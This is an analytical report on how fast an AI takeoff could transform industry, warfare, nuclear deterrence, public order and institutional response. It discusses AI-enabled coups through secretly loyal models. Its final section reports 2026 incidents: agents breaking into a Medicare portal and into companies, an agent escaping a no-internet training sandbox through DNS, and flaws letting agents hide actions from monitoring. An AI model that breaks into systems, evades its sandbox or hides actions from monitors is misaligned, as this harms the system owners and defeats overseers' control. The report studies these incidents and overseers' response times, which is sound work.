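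Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed calculation for the automated factories. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts from US government tables of what every industry buys from every other. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the first in his more technical series, adds the equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out. He then replaces all workers with chips and robots costing $30,000 each, assumes that factories run almost continuously, and puts everything they make into more production.

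The result is a growth rate of 0.79 a year. Roughly, this means that machinery worth $100 produces new machinery at a rate of $79 a year, after the cost of materials and wear. The new machinery also produces more, so the total doubles in 10 to 11 months. If people consume half the output, doubling takes 20 months. Construction delays also add time, but doubling still takes well under two years when all output is reinvested.

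The calculation describes an economy that already consists mostly of machinery, metals and construction, whereas today's economy produces mainly services and consumer goods. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder estimates that, starting from today's economy, energy production would take about four years to double and roughly two more to double again. There would be tens of millions of robots by the fourth year. Existing houses contribute almost nothing to this growth, because they are of little use for building factories and people are living in them.

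Shorter doubling times require changes in how things are made. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* considers removing offices and other buildings that exist only for human staff, using cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and bringing back older production methods that needed more labour but less equipment. Binder estimates that these changes would give a doubling time of four to eight months. An engineer who commented on the article estimated five weeks if all the machinery were five times smaller, since many processes run faster at a smaller scale. The small machines would still have to make full-sized ones to build housing for people.

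Doubling within weeks depends on technology that doesn't yet exist at scale. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates how long a solar power system would take to produce the energy needed to make another one. Current panels take about a year. A thin plastic solar film designed to last only one year might take about ten days, even with storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line. After allowing for the factories and transport, Binder finds that energy supply would permit doubling in ten days to a month. This limit applies to only one industry, and he thinks robots, vehicles and chips could hold growth back more because their supply chains are longer.

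| Estimate | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, from an Epoch AI growth model | 2.6 years | 30% annual growth once a general-purpose robot costs under $10,000 |
| Binder, existing methods | About a year | Industry tables, full automation, all output reinvested |
| Davidson and Hadshar, robot factories | About a year | Today's physical technology, automated thinking |
| Binder, improved choice of methods | 4 to 8 months | Existing and historical production methods |
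| Binder, energy supply only | 10 days to a month | Design for a minimal solar system |
| Davidson and Hadshar, atomic precision | Days or weeks | Experience curves and comparison with organisms |

The estimates of about a year agree partly because they share the assumption of full automation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) describes two earlier reports on explosive growth as useful thought experiments with limited methods. Binder's tables avoid some of that criticism because they come from real industries, but they don't show that a robot can replace a plumber.

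On an experience curve, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. A similar pattern could shorten the time it takes the number of robots to double. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Ten doublings would then take about four and a half years. The doubling time would fall below a week only after 18 doublings, when one million robots would have become about 260 billion. At this rate, learning from production alone can't bring the doubling time down to a week while robots are still scarce. AI research could speed up the technology separately, but the estimate would then depend on inventions rather than on the curve.

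### Comparisons with cars, wars and flies

80,000 Hours suggests that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, might produce 100 million to one billion human-sized robots a year if converted. A robot weighs far less than a car and uses many similar materials, so the comparison is reasonable for metal and floor space, but it fails for some parts. A humanoid needs precise gears, called reducers, at its main joints. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's output of certain reducers would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, 1/200 of the lower estimate.

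They think suppliers could increase production of reducers 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. AI might also design robots that need fewer of these parts, and better software has already allowed simple grippers to do delicate work. But converting a car plant still takes time. Ford needed 8 to 10 months to switch one American factory from petrol to electric vehicles, and a robot differs much more from a petrol car than an electric vehicle does.

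Wartime production is a better test of what urgency and money can achieve. In the Second World War cases that Denain and Rivière collected, American output of tanks and synthetic rubber grew more than fourfold a year, doubling every five or six months. Fighter plane output doubled about every eight months. None of these cases came close to doubling in a month. Governments achieved this growth partly by taking workers, materials and machine tools from civilian industry, a source that eventually runs out. A self-reproducing robot economy would not run out of workers in the same way, so it might sustain its growth for longer.

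If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that people run the expansion, and they don't account for robots building robots. Their figures could therefore be too low if superhuman AI arrived during those three years. Most of the first year would still be spent building factories, which takes at least 6 to 9 months in China and often more than two years in Western countries.

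Organisms reproduce much faster than factories. Some bacteria double in under 20 minutes, and 80,000 Hours points out that a fruit fly grows a brain and a tiny body in about a week. These examples show that matter can copy itself quickly, but they are less useful for predicting the speed of an industry, because a fly eats fruit that a plant has already made and doesn't mine copper, melt steel or generate electricity for anyone else.

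Generation time also rises with size, very roughly with the fourth root of body mass across species. A human-sized animal weighs about 70 million times as much as a fruit fly, so scaling up from fly to human size would lengthen a 10-day generation to about two and a half years. Real animals vary widely around that rule, and machines needn't follow it. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's article objected that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible design, just as a cheetah's top speed doesn't limit how fast a vehicle can go. This fair objection removes a reason to think weekly doubling is impossible, but it doesn't provide a design that achieves it.

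### Mines, power, permits and mistakes

A growing economy would have to mine poorer ores. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne during the first several doublings. Because mining is only about 1% of output, this would lengthen the doubling time by only about a week. The time needed to open a mine is a stronger objection to fast growth. According to the International Energy Agency, large mines that opened in the 2010s took more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to production. Much of that time went to exploration, finance and permits, which AI and a determined government might shorten, but crews would still have to dig the mine and build the plant.

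Machine tools and chips could also run short. Binder accepts that the tools needed to make the first robots are scarce, but in his model the machinery industry doubles within months because it starts so small. Some readers of his series argued that chip factories take too long to build for their output to double every year. He replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so investors could afford to build far more factories. His reply addresses the cost of chips better than the delay, because extra money can't always speed up the construction of such complicated machinery.

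Energy limits growth more than ore does. Binder calculates that building the equipment for an economy four times today's size would use most of the remaining oil. Solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants could replace oil, but at today's costs the doubling time would be closer to two years. Only the one-year plastic film, or something like it, would bring the doubling time for energy down to weeks.

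Delays become much more damaging as growth speeds up. In a simple model from the third part of Binder's series, new equipment becomes useful only after a delay, D. To double every T, existing equipment must produce new equipment, measured as a share of its own value, at the rate:

a = (ln 2 / T) · 2^(D/T)

With a doubling time of a year and a delay of six months, equipment must produce about 98% of its own value a year. With a doubling time of a week and a delay of four weeks, about the time concrete takes to cure fully, it must produce 11 times its own value a week, more than 700 times the rate Binder finds for existing methods. Cutting the delay to a day would reduce the requirement to about 77% a week, still some 50 times his rate. Weekly doubling therefore requires avoiding slow materials almost completely.

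Binder doubts that regulation could stop an industrial explosion, because a permissive state or country could take the business that others refused. His argument applies well to robot factories, which can be built almost anywhere, but poorly to homes, which have to be built where people live. Faster building permits in Nevada do little for a family in Manchester, where neighbours can still object to a new block of flats in their street.

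Trial and error is harder to avoid, because testing whether a material lasts is the kind of slow experiment that Forethought expects AI to speed up least. In 2023 the British government told more than 100 schools in England to close buildings or parts of them because a lightweight concrete, popular from the 1950s to the 1990s, could collapse without warning. Engineers can heat, wet and load a new material in a laboratory to imitate ageing, and an AI might predict its weaknesses well, but nobody could confirm within weeks that it would hold up a roof for 50 years. Equipment that lasts only a year makes sense in a fast-growing economy, but most people want their houses to last much longer.

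Some tasks might also remain beyond robots. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, they could all move to that task while machines did the other 19, and output could grow up to 20-fold without more workers. That growth depends on people being able to move easily into the remaining jobs. If that task is certifying electrical work, for example, a dismissed accountant would need training first.

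### What rebuilding in weeks would require

Suppose a disaster destroyed 1.5 million American homes, about 1% of the total, and an AI tried to replace them in four weeks. It would have to finish homes about 12 times as fast as the country does now. If each home took 3,500 hours of labour and each robot worked 600 hours in those four weeks, the job would need almost nine million capable robots. If each home weighed 100 tonnes with its foundations, lorries carrying 20 tonnes each would have to make about 270,000 deliveries a day.

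A takeoff that managed this would have to assume all of the following:

- Millions of robots already exist, or machines double about once a week from a large enough start.
- Factories can make building materials about 12 times as fast as today, or builders can use a new material that needs no long test.
- Land, permits, roads, water pipes and sewers are ready.
- Whoever controls the machines wants to build homes instead of more machines.

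The first two could become true after several years of an industrial explosion. Rebuilding in weeks would then be the last phase of a much longer process. For them to become true within weeks of a jump in AI ability, a new manufacturing technology would have to work almost immediately, using equipment people had built before the jump.

The last assumption conflicts with rapid growth. In Binder's model, the quickest way to get a large amount of anything, including homes, is to invest first in machines that make machines and switch to the final product near the end. He also expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers at the beginning, which would raise the prices of physical goods. New homes might therefore become more expensive in the first years of an industrial explosion. Binder thinks automated industry could give everyone the living standard of a wealthy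 American within about a decade of full automation. He estimates that this would take more than ten times today's physical output.

People who need shelter within weeks are more likely to find it in existing buildings than in new ones. In 2022 Poland took in more than a million Ukrainian refugees within about two months, and many of them stayed in private homes. An AI could match families to spare rooms in minutes and arrange their transport, but the owners would have to agree to let them in.

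## Armed forces, police and public order

Recruiting and equipping an army takes years, but an order can redirect an existing one within an hour. A takeoff could therefore affect security sooner than it affects housing or farming, even with no new soldiers or weapons.

### A few months' lead

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals. Bostrom popularized the term in *Superintelligence*. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines it more narrowly, as a state's ability to disable every other state's nuclear weapons at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

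A small lead could become decisive if research speeds up enough. Suppose one country is three months ahead of another. At the old pace of research, that lead would hardly matter in a war. If research speeds up tenfold, as Davidson and Houlden think possible, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years did before. If weapons research speeds up equally, the leader might soon have defences and code-breaking tools that its rival can't match.

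But the rival would reach the same point three months later, or sooner if it stole the leader's model. The leader would have only that long to turn better AI into something usable in war. In 1991 the United States and its allies had far better aircraft, sensors and guided weapons than Iraq, and their ground offensive lasted 100 hours. But assembling the forces had taken more than five months, and the bombing before the offensive took another five weeks.

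Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* lists military power, cyberattacks, persuasion and enough money to buy out rivals as possible sources of a leading state's advantage. In Christiano's account of an AI takeover, AI systems use similar means. These means require very different amounts of physical work.

### Cyber operations and persuasion

Software alone can disrupt an army. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukraine's armed forces used. The attack also cut remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Ukrainian units used other links, and replacement satellite terminals began arriving within days.

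The political scientist James Fearon expects most such damage to be temporary. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, he argues that an attacker who disabled a rival's command system would still need physical force to make the result last. He also thinks cyberattacks could make both sides more cautious, because a general whose radar fails can't tell whether an enemy hacked it or a part wore out, and so has less confidence in any complicated plan.

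Fearon makes an exception for a country whose AI can find every intruder in its own systems while disabling the other side's systems. He doesn't know whether that is realistic, but this ability could make an ordinary attack much more effective for a while. It is more likely to arise in a fast takeoff than under gradual progress, because one side might have the better AI before the other could copy it.

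Persuasion also needs only software and a way to reach people. In March 2022, hackers posted a fake video on a Ukrainian television channel's website that showed President Zelensky telling his troops to surrender. The forgery was crude, and he answered with a real video the same day. A better forgery would do more harm, particularly if the phone network was down and he couldn't reply.

Persuading a whole population is much harder than fooling one unit for an hour. Fearon calls it fanciful that an AI could quickly persuade huge majorities of any view. He expects propaganda to make people more divided and less willing to trust anyone. He also points out that even a brilliant AI can't predict some decisions. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two routes, the AI can't know the choice until the general gives the order.

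### Drones and new weapons

The war in Ukraine gives the best current evidence of how fast a country can produce simple weapons. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026), published in July, reports the president's claim of 10 million and his target of 20 million. The 10 million may not be actual output. A month earlier, according to *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість* (Костенко, 2026), Zelensky said he expected to reach that number by the end of the year. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones* describes it as production capacity.

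Independent analysts give lower numbers, about 4 million drones in 2025 and 5 to 6 million in 2026, according to TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world*. But in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*, the serviceman and former MP Yegor Firsov puts the 2026 total for FPV (first-person view) drones alone at 8 to 9 million. These are small, cheap drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Ukrainian intelligence puts Russia's output at 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year, according to TechRadar's *L'Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial*. All the officials involved have reasons to make Ukraine look strong, and none of these figures comes from an audit.

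Even the analysts' estimate works out to about 100,000 drones a week. An existing industry could therefore supply a very large force during a takeoff lasting months, but it could not expand much in that time. Growth from 4 million drones a year to between 5 and 6 million implies a doubling time of 20 months to three years. Zelensky's own figures, which rise from a pledge of 1 million for 2024 to 10 million in 2026, imply about seven months. Ukraine achieved this growth during a war for its survival, with foreign money and parts.

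Numbers matter because of an equation that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. If every weapon on each side can fire at every weapon on the other, then

fighting strength = quality of each weapon × (number of weapons)²

If a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, a force with half as many drones needs drones four times as good to be equal. ScienceBlog reports that RAND researchers used a model of this kind in 2026 and found that 950 cheap drones would beat a smaller number of better ones. The square rule assumes that all the drones can fight at once. They can't in a narrow street, so the advantage of numbers is smaller there.

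An AI software update might let a unit's existing drones find targets despite radio jamming, or coordinate an attack without a pilot for each drone, if their onboard computers are powerful enough. Soldiers would still need to learn when to trust the new software. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) summarises RAND's wider advice to the American armed forces, which is to use AI for mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command (letting junior commanders decide how to carry out an order). Officers have to practise mission command, so an army can't gain it through a software update alone.

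New types of weapon take longer still. Fearon gives the example of an AI that works out how to make drone swarms fight superbly. People must then build the factories and settle thousands of small questions about production, and the armed forces must then settle thousands more about how to use the swarm. The American F-35 fighter took almost 14 years to go from the main development contract to the first combat-ready squadron. Simple weapons can take much less time. UA.News reports that Ukraine's defence ministry certified 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, or about six a day, though many were probably variations on models that troops already used.

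The table separates the work that AI could do immediately from the work that would follow.

| Means | Possible within days, using software | Slower physical or human work |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Finding weaknesses, disabling poorly protected systems | Entering isolated systems, sending forces to exploit the disruption |
| Persuasion | False orders, messages tailored to one person | Winning lasting loyalty |
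| Drones | Better guidance for suitable existing drones | More motors, batteries and airframes, trained units |
| New weapons | Designs and simulations | Prototypes, tests, factories and exercises |

The slow stages of a surprise attack can go unseen. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers at airfields deep inside Russia with 117 drones, which it had smuggled close to the airfields in lorries. The strikes took one day, after about 18 months of planning. An AI might shorten the planning, but somebody would still have to transport the drones by road.

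### Whether a nuclear first strike could become safe

Better drones would not let a country safely invade a rival with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make an American invasion extremely dangerous. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear states to an auction. Each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can win.

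In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the former White House official Nikita Lalwani lists three ways to prevent a second strike. An attacker could destroy all the victim's weapons, disable the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the victim launches. Her co-author Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, says submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy because they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and their engines are quieter than the sea around them. Nuclear submarines have even collided underwater. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single one could ruin the attack.

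Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the opposing case. He accepts that an attacker would have to do several things at once:

- Prevent the victim from launching as soon as it sees the attack coming.
- Find and destroy submarines and mobile launchers.
- Hit every missile silo.
- Intercept whatever survives.
- Overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

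Pimpale thinks cost has been the main obstacle to missile defence and submarine tracking, and that AI could remove it by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, stopping 1,000 missiles costs ten times as much as building them. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the same defence costs a tenth as much as the missiles. The leading country could also afford large fleets of radar and laser satellites to spot submarines, and underwater drones to follow them. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. He thinks this would reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, making political leaders more willing to order one.

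His own data suggest that the tenfold saving would be difficult. At two American rocket companies, research and development accounted for 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales for another 21% to 22%. If AI made all of that free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the saving would have to come from production. Pimpale replies that many parts are expensive for reasons AI could remove. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. This is a fair point about satellites, but it doesn't apply to steel, fuel or launch pads.

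Besides the cost, an attacker would need near-perfect reliability. If it has to destroy 110 submarines and mobile launchers, with an independent 99% chance of success against each, it destroys them all only about one time in three. At 99.9% it succeeds about nine times in ten, which still leaves about a 10% risk of nuclear retaliation. Missile defence could lower that risk, but Rodriguez notes in her summary of the interview that nobody can rehearse the whole attack against the real target. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI to have located every Chinese weapon.

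The victim can also respond. Fearon suggests decoys, isolated control systems, weapons hidden in orbit or on the seabed, and missile submarines in large lakes such as Superior and Baikal. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. The United States was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the Cold War, but it did not attack.

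These replies are weaker for countries with few weapons. Britain normally has only one armed submarine on patrol, so an attacker would need to find one vessel rather than a dozen. Pimpale also thinks a country far behind in AI would pay more for each new silo than its rival would pay to defeat that silo.

A fast takeoff makes the dispute harder to settle, because the usual replies depend on the victim having time to respond. Lalwani agrees that such a takeoff could change the calculation. But the attacker would also need time, since its satellites and interceptors would take years to build. Within weeks, it could mostly only improve its analysis of data from existing sensors, while the victim could send more submarines to sea and scatter its mobile launchers. On present evidence, Fearon's side has the stronger argument for a takeoff lasting weeks or months. Pimpale's case is more serious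 for a lead that lasts many years.

Governments could still act on a mistaken belief. Karl Mueller, in the same RAND collection, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. Leaders who think a rival is about to gain an unbeatable lead might attack its data centres first, and that belief can spread through a government in a day. A later paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), treats the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage as a danger in itself. It proposes making AI companies and their supplies harder to disrupt, so that such an attack would achieve less.

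### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Rulers have always depended on other people to enforce their orders at home. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers hesitated. Members of parliament climbed fences to enter the building, and about two and a half hours after the declaration they voted to lift martial law. The Constitutional Court later credited this partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Machines that obeyed at once might have closed the building before the vote.

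In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a coup now requires. A head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could then seize power with very few human allies. They describe three ways this could happen.

The most direct way to concentrate power using AI is to give the jobs of soldiers and officials to AI systems openly loyal to one leader. A president might say this would save money or help the country keep up with a foreign army. Once the systems were in place, the president could order them to ignore a court or close a newspaper.

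Someone at an AI company might also secretly train a model to be loyal to them while it appeared to serve its customers. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass on the hidden loyalty, and an army might later install one of those successors, unaware of the loyalty. The army's adoption of the model, which is the slow step, would then happen openly and with everyone's consent before the coup began.

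The third danger is exclusive access. In a fast takeoff, a few people might control an AI much better at hacking, planning and weapons design than any system their opponents could use. It could do the work of a large, expert staff without any employees who might warn a journalist. The paper recommends that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and share powerful abilities among several institutions.

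Armed forces still consist mostly of people. Drones can threaten a crowd, but they can't yet search a ministry, guard prisoners or run a tax office, so a fully automated coup is unlikely in the near future. The need for people gives less protection against a coup by a few loyal soldiers using AI, since past coups have succeeded with small forces while the rest of the army stayed in barracks.

AI might also refuse unlawful orders more reliably than people do. Soldiers obey such orders out of fear, ambition or habit, and a model trained to follow the constitution might have none of these motives. But a government can retrain a model or replace it with a more obedient one faster than it could find thousands of new soldiers. So the protection depends on who is allowed to change the model and who would notice a change.

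Competition offers some protection too. If the army, the courts and the opposition use AI from different companies, one corrupt model won't control them all. A takeoff that leaves one company far ahead would weaken this protection. The plotters would also have to trust their AI, because it would have the power to remove them as well. That might deter a careful general but not a reckless one. The report is an argument about future systems, and no country has yet had a coup of this kind.

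Surveillance needs fewer machines than a coup. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 people, and many of them read letters, listened to calls or wrote reports. AI can now do much of that work. A government that already collects phone records and camera footage could analyse them within days of obtaining a better model, though it would still need police officers to make arrests.

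### How people behave when services fail

Most people don't panic or loot when a disaster strikes. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli and his colleagues studied disasters for decades and found that survivors usually behave sensibly, look for their families and help strangers. Panic, in the strict sense of headlong flight without regard for others, is rare. John Drury, Chris Cocking and Steve Reicher reached a similar conclusion in their 2009 study of the London bombings of July 2005. Survivors stuck in dark, smoke-filled trains described people helping each other far more often than pushing others aside.

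Neighbours also do much of the rescue work, because they are already there. According to one widely cited estimate, family members and neighbours rescued about three quarters of the people pulled from collapsed buildings after the 1995 Kobe earthquake in Japan.

Officials who expect chaos can make matters worse. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, many reports of murder and rape among evacuees turned out to be false or exaggerated. Some looting did happen, though some of it was people taking food and water. The mayor ordered 1,500 police officers to stop search and rescue and deal with looters. Days later, police shot unarmed people on the Danziger Bridge, killing two. In a takeoff, a false report of riots could do similar damage if it persuaded a government to send troops into a city that was coping.

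New York's blackouts show that the same city can react very differently:

| Blackout | Time it began | Approximate length in the city | Disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1965 | 5:27 p.m. | Up to 13 hours | Very little |
| 13 July 1977 | About 9:35 p.m. | 25 hours | More than 1,600 shops looted or damaged, more than 1,000 fires, about 3,800 arrests |
| 14 August 2003 | About 4:10 p.m. | 29 hours | About 850 arrests overnight, fewer than on a normal day |

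The timing of New York's 1977 blackout probably contributed to the looting. Most shopkeepers had gone home, whereas in 1965 and 2003 many were still at work when the power failed and could lock up or stay on guard. The city was also in a financial crisis, had laid off thousands of police officers, and had very high unemployment in the districts where looting was worst. Darkness and heat can't fully explain the looting, since the 2003 blackout was also in summer and lasted longer but led to far less of it. Robert Curvin and Bruce Porter, who studied the looting soon afterwards, found that experienced criminals began it and other residents joined in later.

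The three blackouts suggest that a power cut would be more dangerous after a takeoff had put many people out of work than it would be today. However, three cases are too few to show how much each cause contributed.

### Hostile, long or unexplained failures

The outages in which people stayed calm, including the one in Spain and Portugal in 2025, mostly ended within about a day. People could assume that engineers were working on the problem and that shops would reopen. Research on such cases is a poor guide to how people would behave in a failure that lasts for weeks or is caused by an enemy who is still active.

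Venezuela's blackout of March 2019 lasted several days in much of the country. In Maracaibo, serious looting began on about the fourth day, and the local business association counted more than 500 looted businesses. People there had smaller food reserves than New Yorkers did in the 2003 blackout, and less reason to believe official promises. Quarantelli also found mass looting after Hurricane Hugo hit the Caribbean island of St Croix in 1989. He thought mass looting required an unusual combination of conditions, including severe damage, great inequality and ineffective police.

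Police forces can also stop working. In February 2017, officers' relatives blocked the gates of police barracks in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo in a dispute over pay, and patrols largely stopped. The state recorded more than 100 killings in about a week, compared with about three a day the year before. Shops and schools closed even though they had power. This is one case, from a state with serious gang violence, and a quieter place might have fared much better. Still, it is a reason not to assume that neighbours' goodwill can replace the police for long.

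When the phone system fails, victims can be unable to reach police who are still at work. In June 2023 a fault in Britain's emergency call service stopped nearly 14,000 calls from getting through in one day. The regulator, Ofcom, found no confirmed case of serious harm as a result. In a long outage, police could patrol more streets on foot and post officers at known places where people could ask for help, but they would still reach many emergencies later than usual.

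When a failure is unexplained, people can't tell which advice is safe. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false warning of a ballistic missile to phones across the state and took 38 minutes to send a correction the same way. Some people hid in bathtubs or storm drains, and many called their families. During a hostile takeoff, people might receive several contradictory messages instead of a single false one, each apparently from the police. Even a true instruction to leave home could then fail, because cautious people would wait for proof.

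### What could change within days

Orders could change fastest, since a corrupted command system or a convincing forgery could redirect a police force within hours. How long the change lasted would depend on whether officers checked the order with someone they knew. Surveillance could expand within days wherever the cameras and records already exist. Public trust could fall just as quickly, and it would be harder to restore than a computer system, because people who had followed a false warning would have good reason to doubt later warnings, even true ones.

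A new robot police force could not appear in that time. American police forces have about 700,000 sworn officers. Manufacturers made 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and if output doubled every six months, they would need about three years to make 700,000. That assumes every robot could do an officer's job and none went to other buyers. New submarines and large satellite fleets would take longer. The quickest change in physical force would come from taking over existing weapons. For example, whoever controlled Ukraine's drone factories and delivery orders could redirect about 100,000 drones in the first week without building a new production line.

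## How quickly governments, companies and households can respond

To stop a harmful AI system, somebody has to notice the harm (detection), work out which system caused it (attribution), choose a response (decision) and carry it out (action). Several incidents in 2026 left records detailed enough to time these steps. None involved a superhuman AI, and much of the delay came from people and their procedures.

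### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in California), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare server follow its instructions without a password, and opened non-public files.

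The response took three months, even though OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records and the deputy prime minister, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, called the impact "relatively minor".

| Australian date | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident while reviewing old runs | Up to 54 days |
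| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | About 29 days |
| 11 September | The agency reads the email | 36 hours |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 4 days |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears about it | 4 days |

The agency did not detect the intrusion on its own. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why. Attribution is often difficult after a cyberattack, but the agency could identify the culprit immediately because OpenAI named it in an email, which an AI running on stolen chips would not have sent.

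OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and has since said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI emailed a public inbox that agency staff checked once a day. The staff then spent a weekend and two working days on a problem they rated as low in impact. They would probably have taken less than those four days if lives had been at risk.

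Google was also slow to tell the public that its Gemini model broke into three companies during a test in May. It disclosed the break-ins on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

### From alert to shutdown

A company watching its own agents can respond much faster. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the activity.

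On 20 September, soon after these arrangements were in place, an OpenAI agent sent questions to an outside chatbot during a training run that was supposed to have no live internet access. It sent them through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up internet addresses. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that an alert came about 15 minutes later and a person began examining it three minutes after that. Staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run should have stopped automatically, and that when it didn't, people were unsure whether to stop it.

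Detection met OpenAI's target, and attribution was immediate because the agent was in OpenAI's own system. But if the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the decision took about five times as long as it should have. In other cases, attribution can be slow even inside the company responsible. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to find that its own agents had probably carried it out.

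### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies have also stopped work for longer periods. Several of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards.

| Company | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that a coming model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
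| OpenAI, summer | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August, with no end date given |
| Anthropic, summer | Three break-ins by its models, disclosed in July | Outside hacking tests and riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks for the riskier training |
| OpenAI, September | The DNS incident | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until 1 October |
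| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to the company | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |

All the pauses were partial. OpenAI wrote that its summer pause "did not halt all research". Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped its in-house tests of unreleased models only briefly. By 31 August it had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, though its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says some high-risk training environments still needed manual review.

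OpenAI's September pause was the broadest, but it was short. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* puts it at 11 days, counted from the day staff stopped the affected run. OpenAI paused the rest of the work later, so the wider pause was probably shorter. During the pause, OpenAI had agents attack its defences. They found previously unknown ways to reach the internet, and the company closed them.

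OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. The day before, METR and the safety group Redwood Research had described weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

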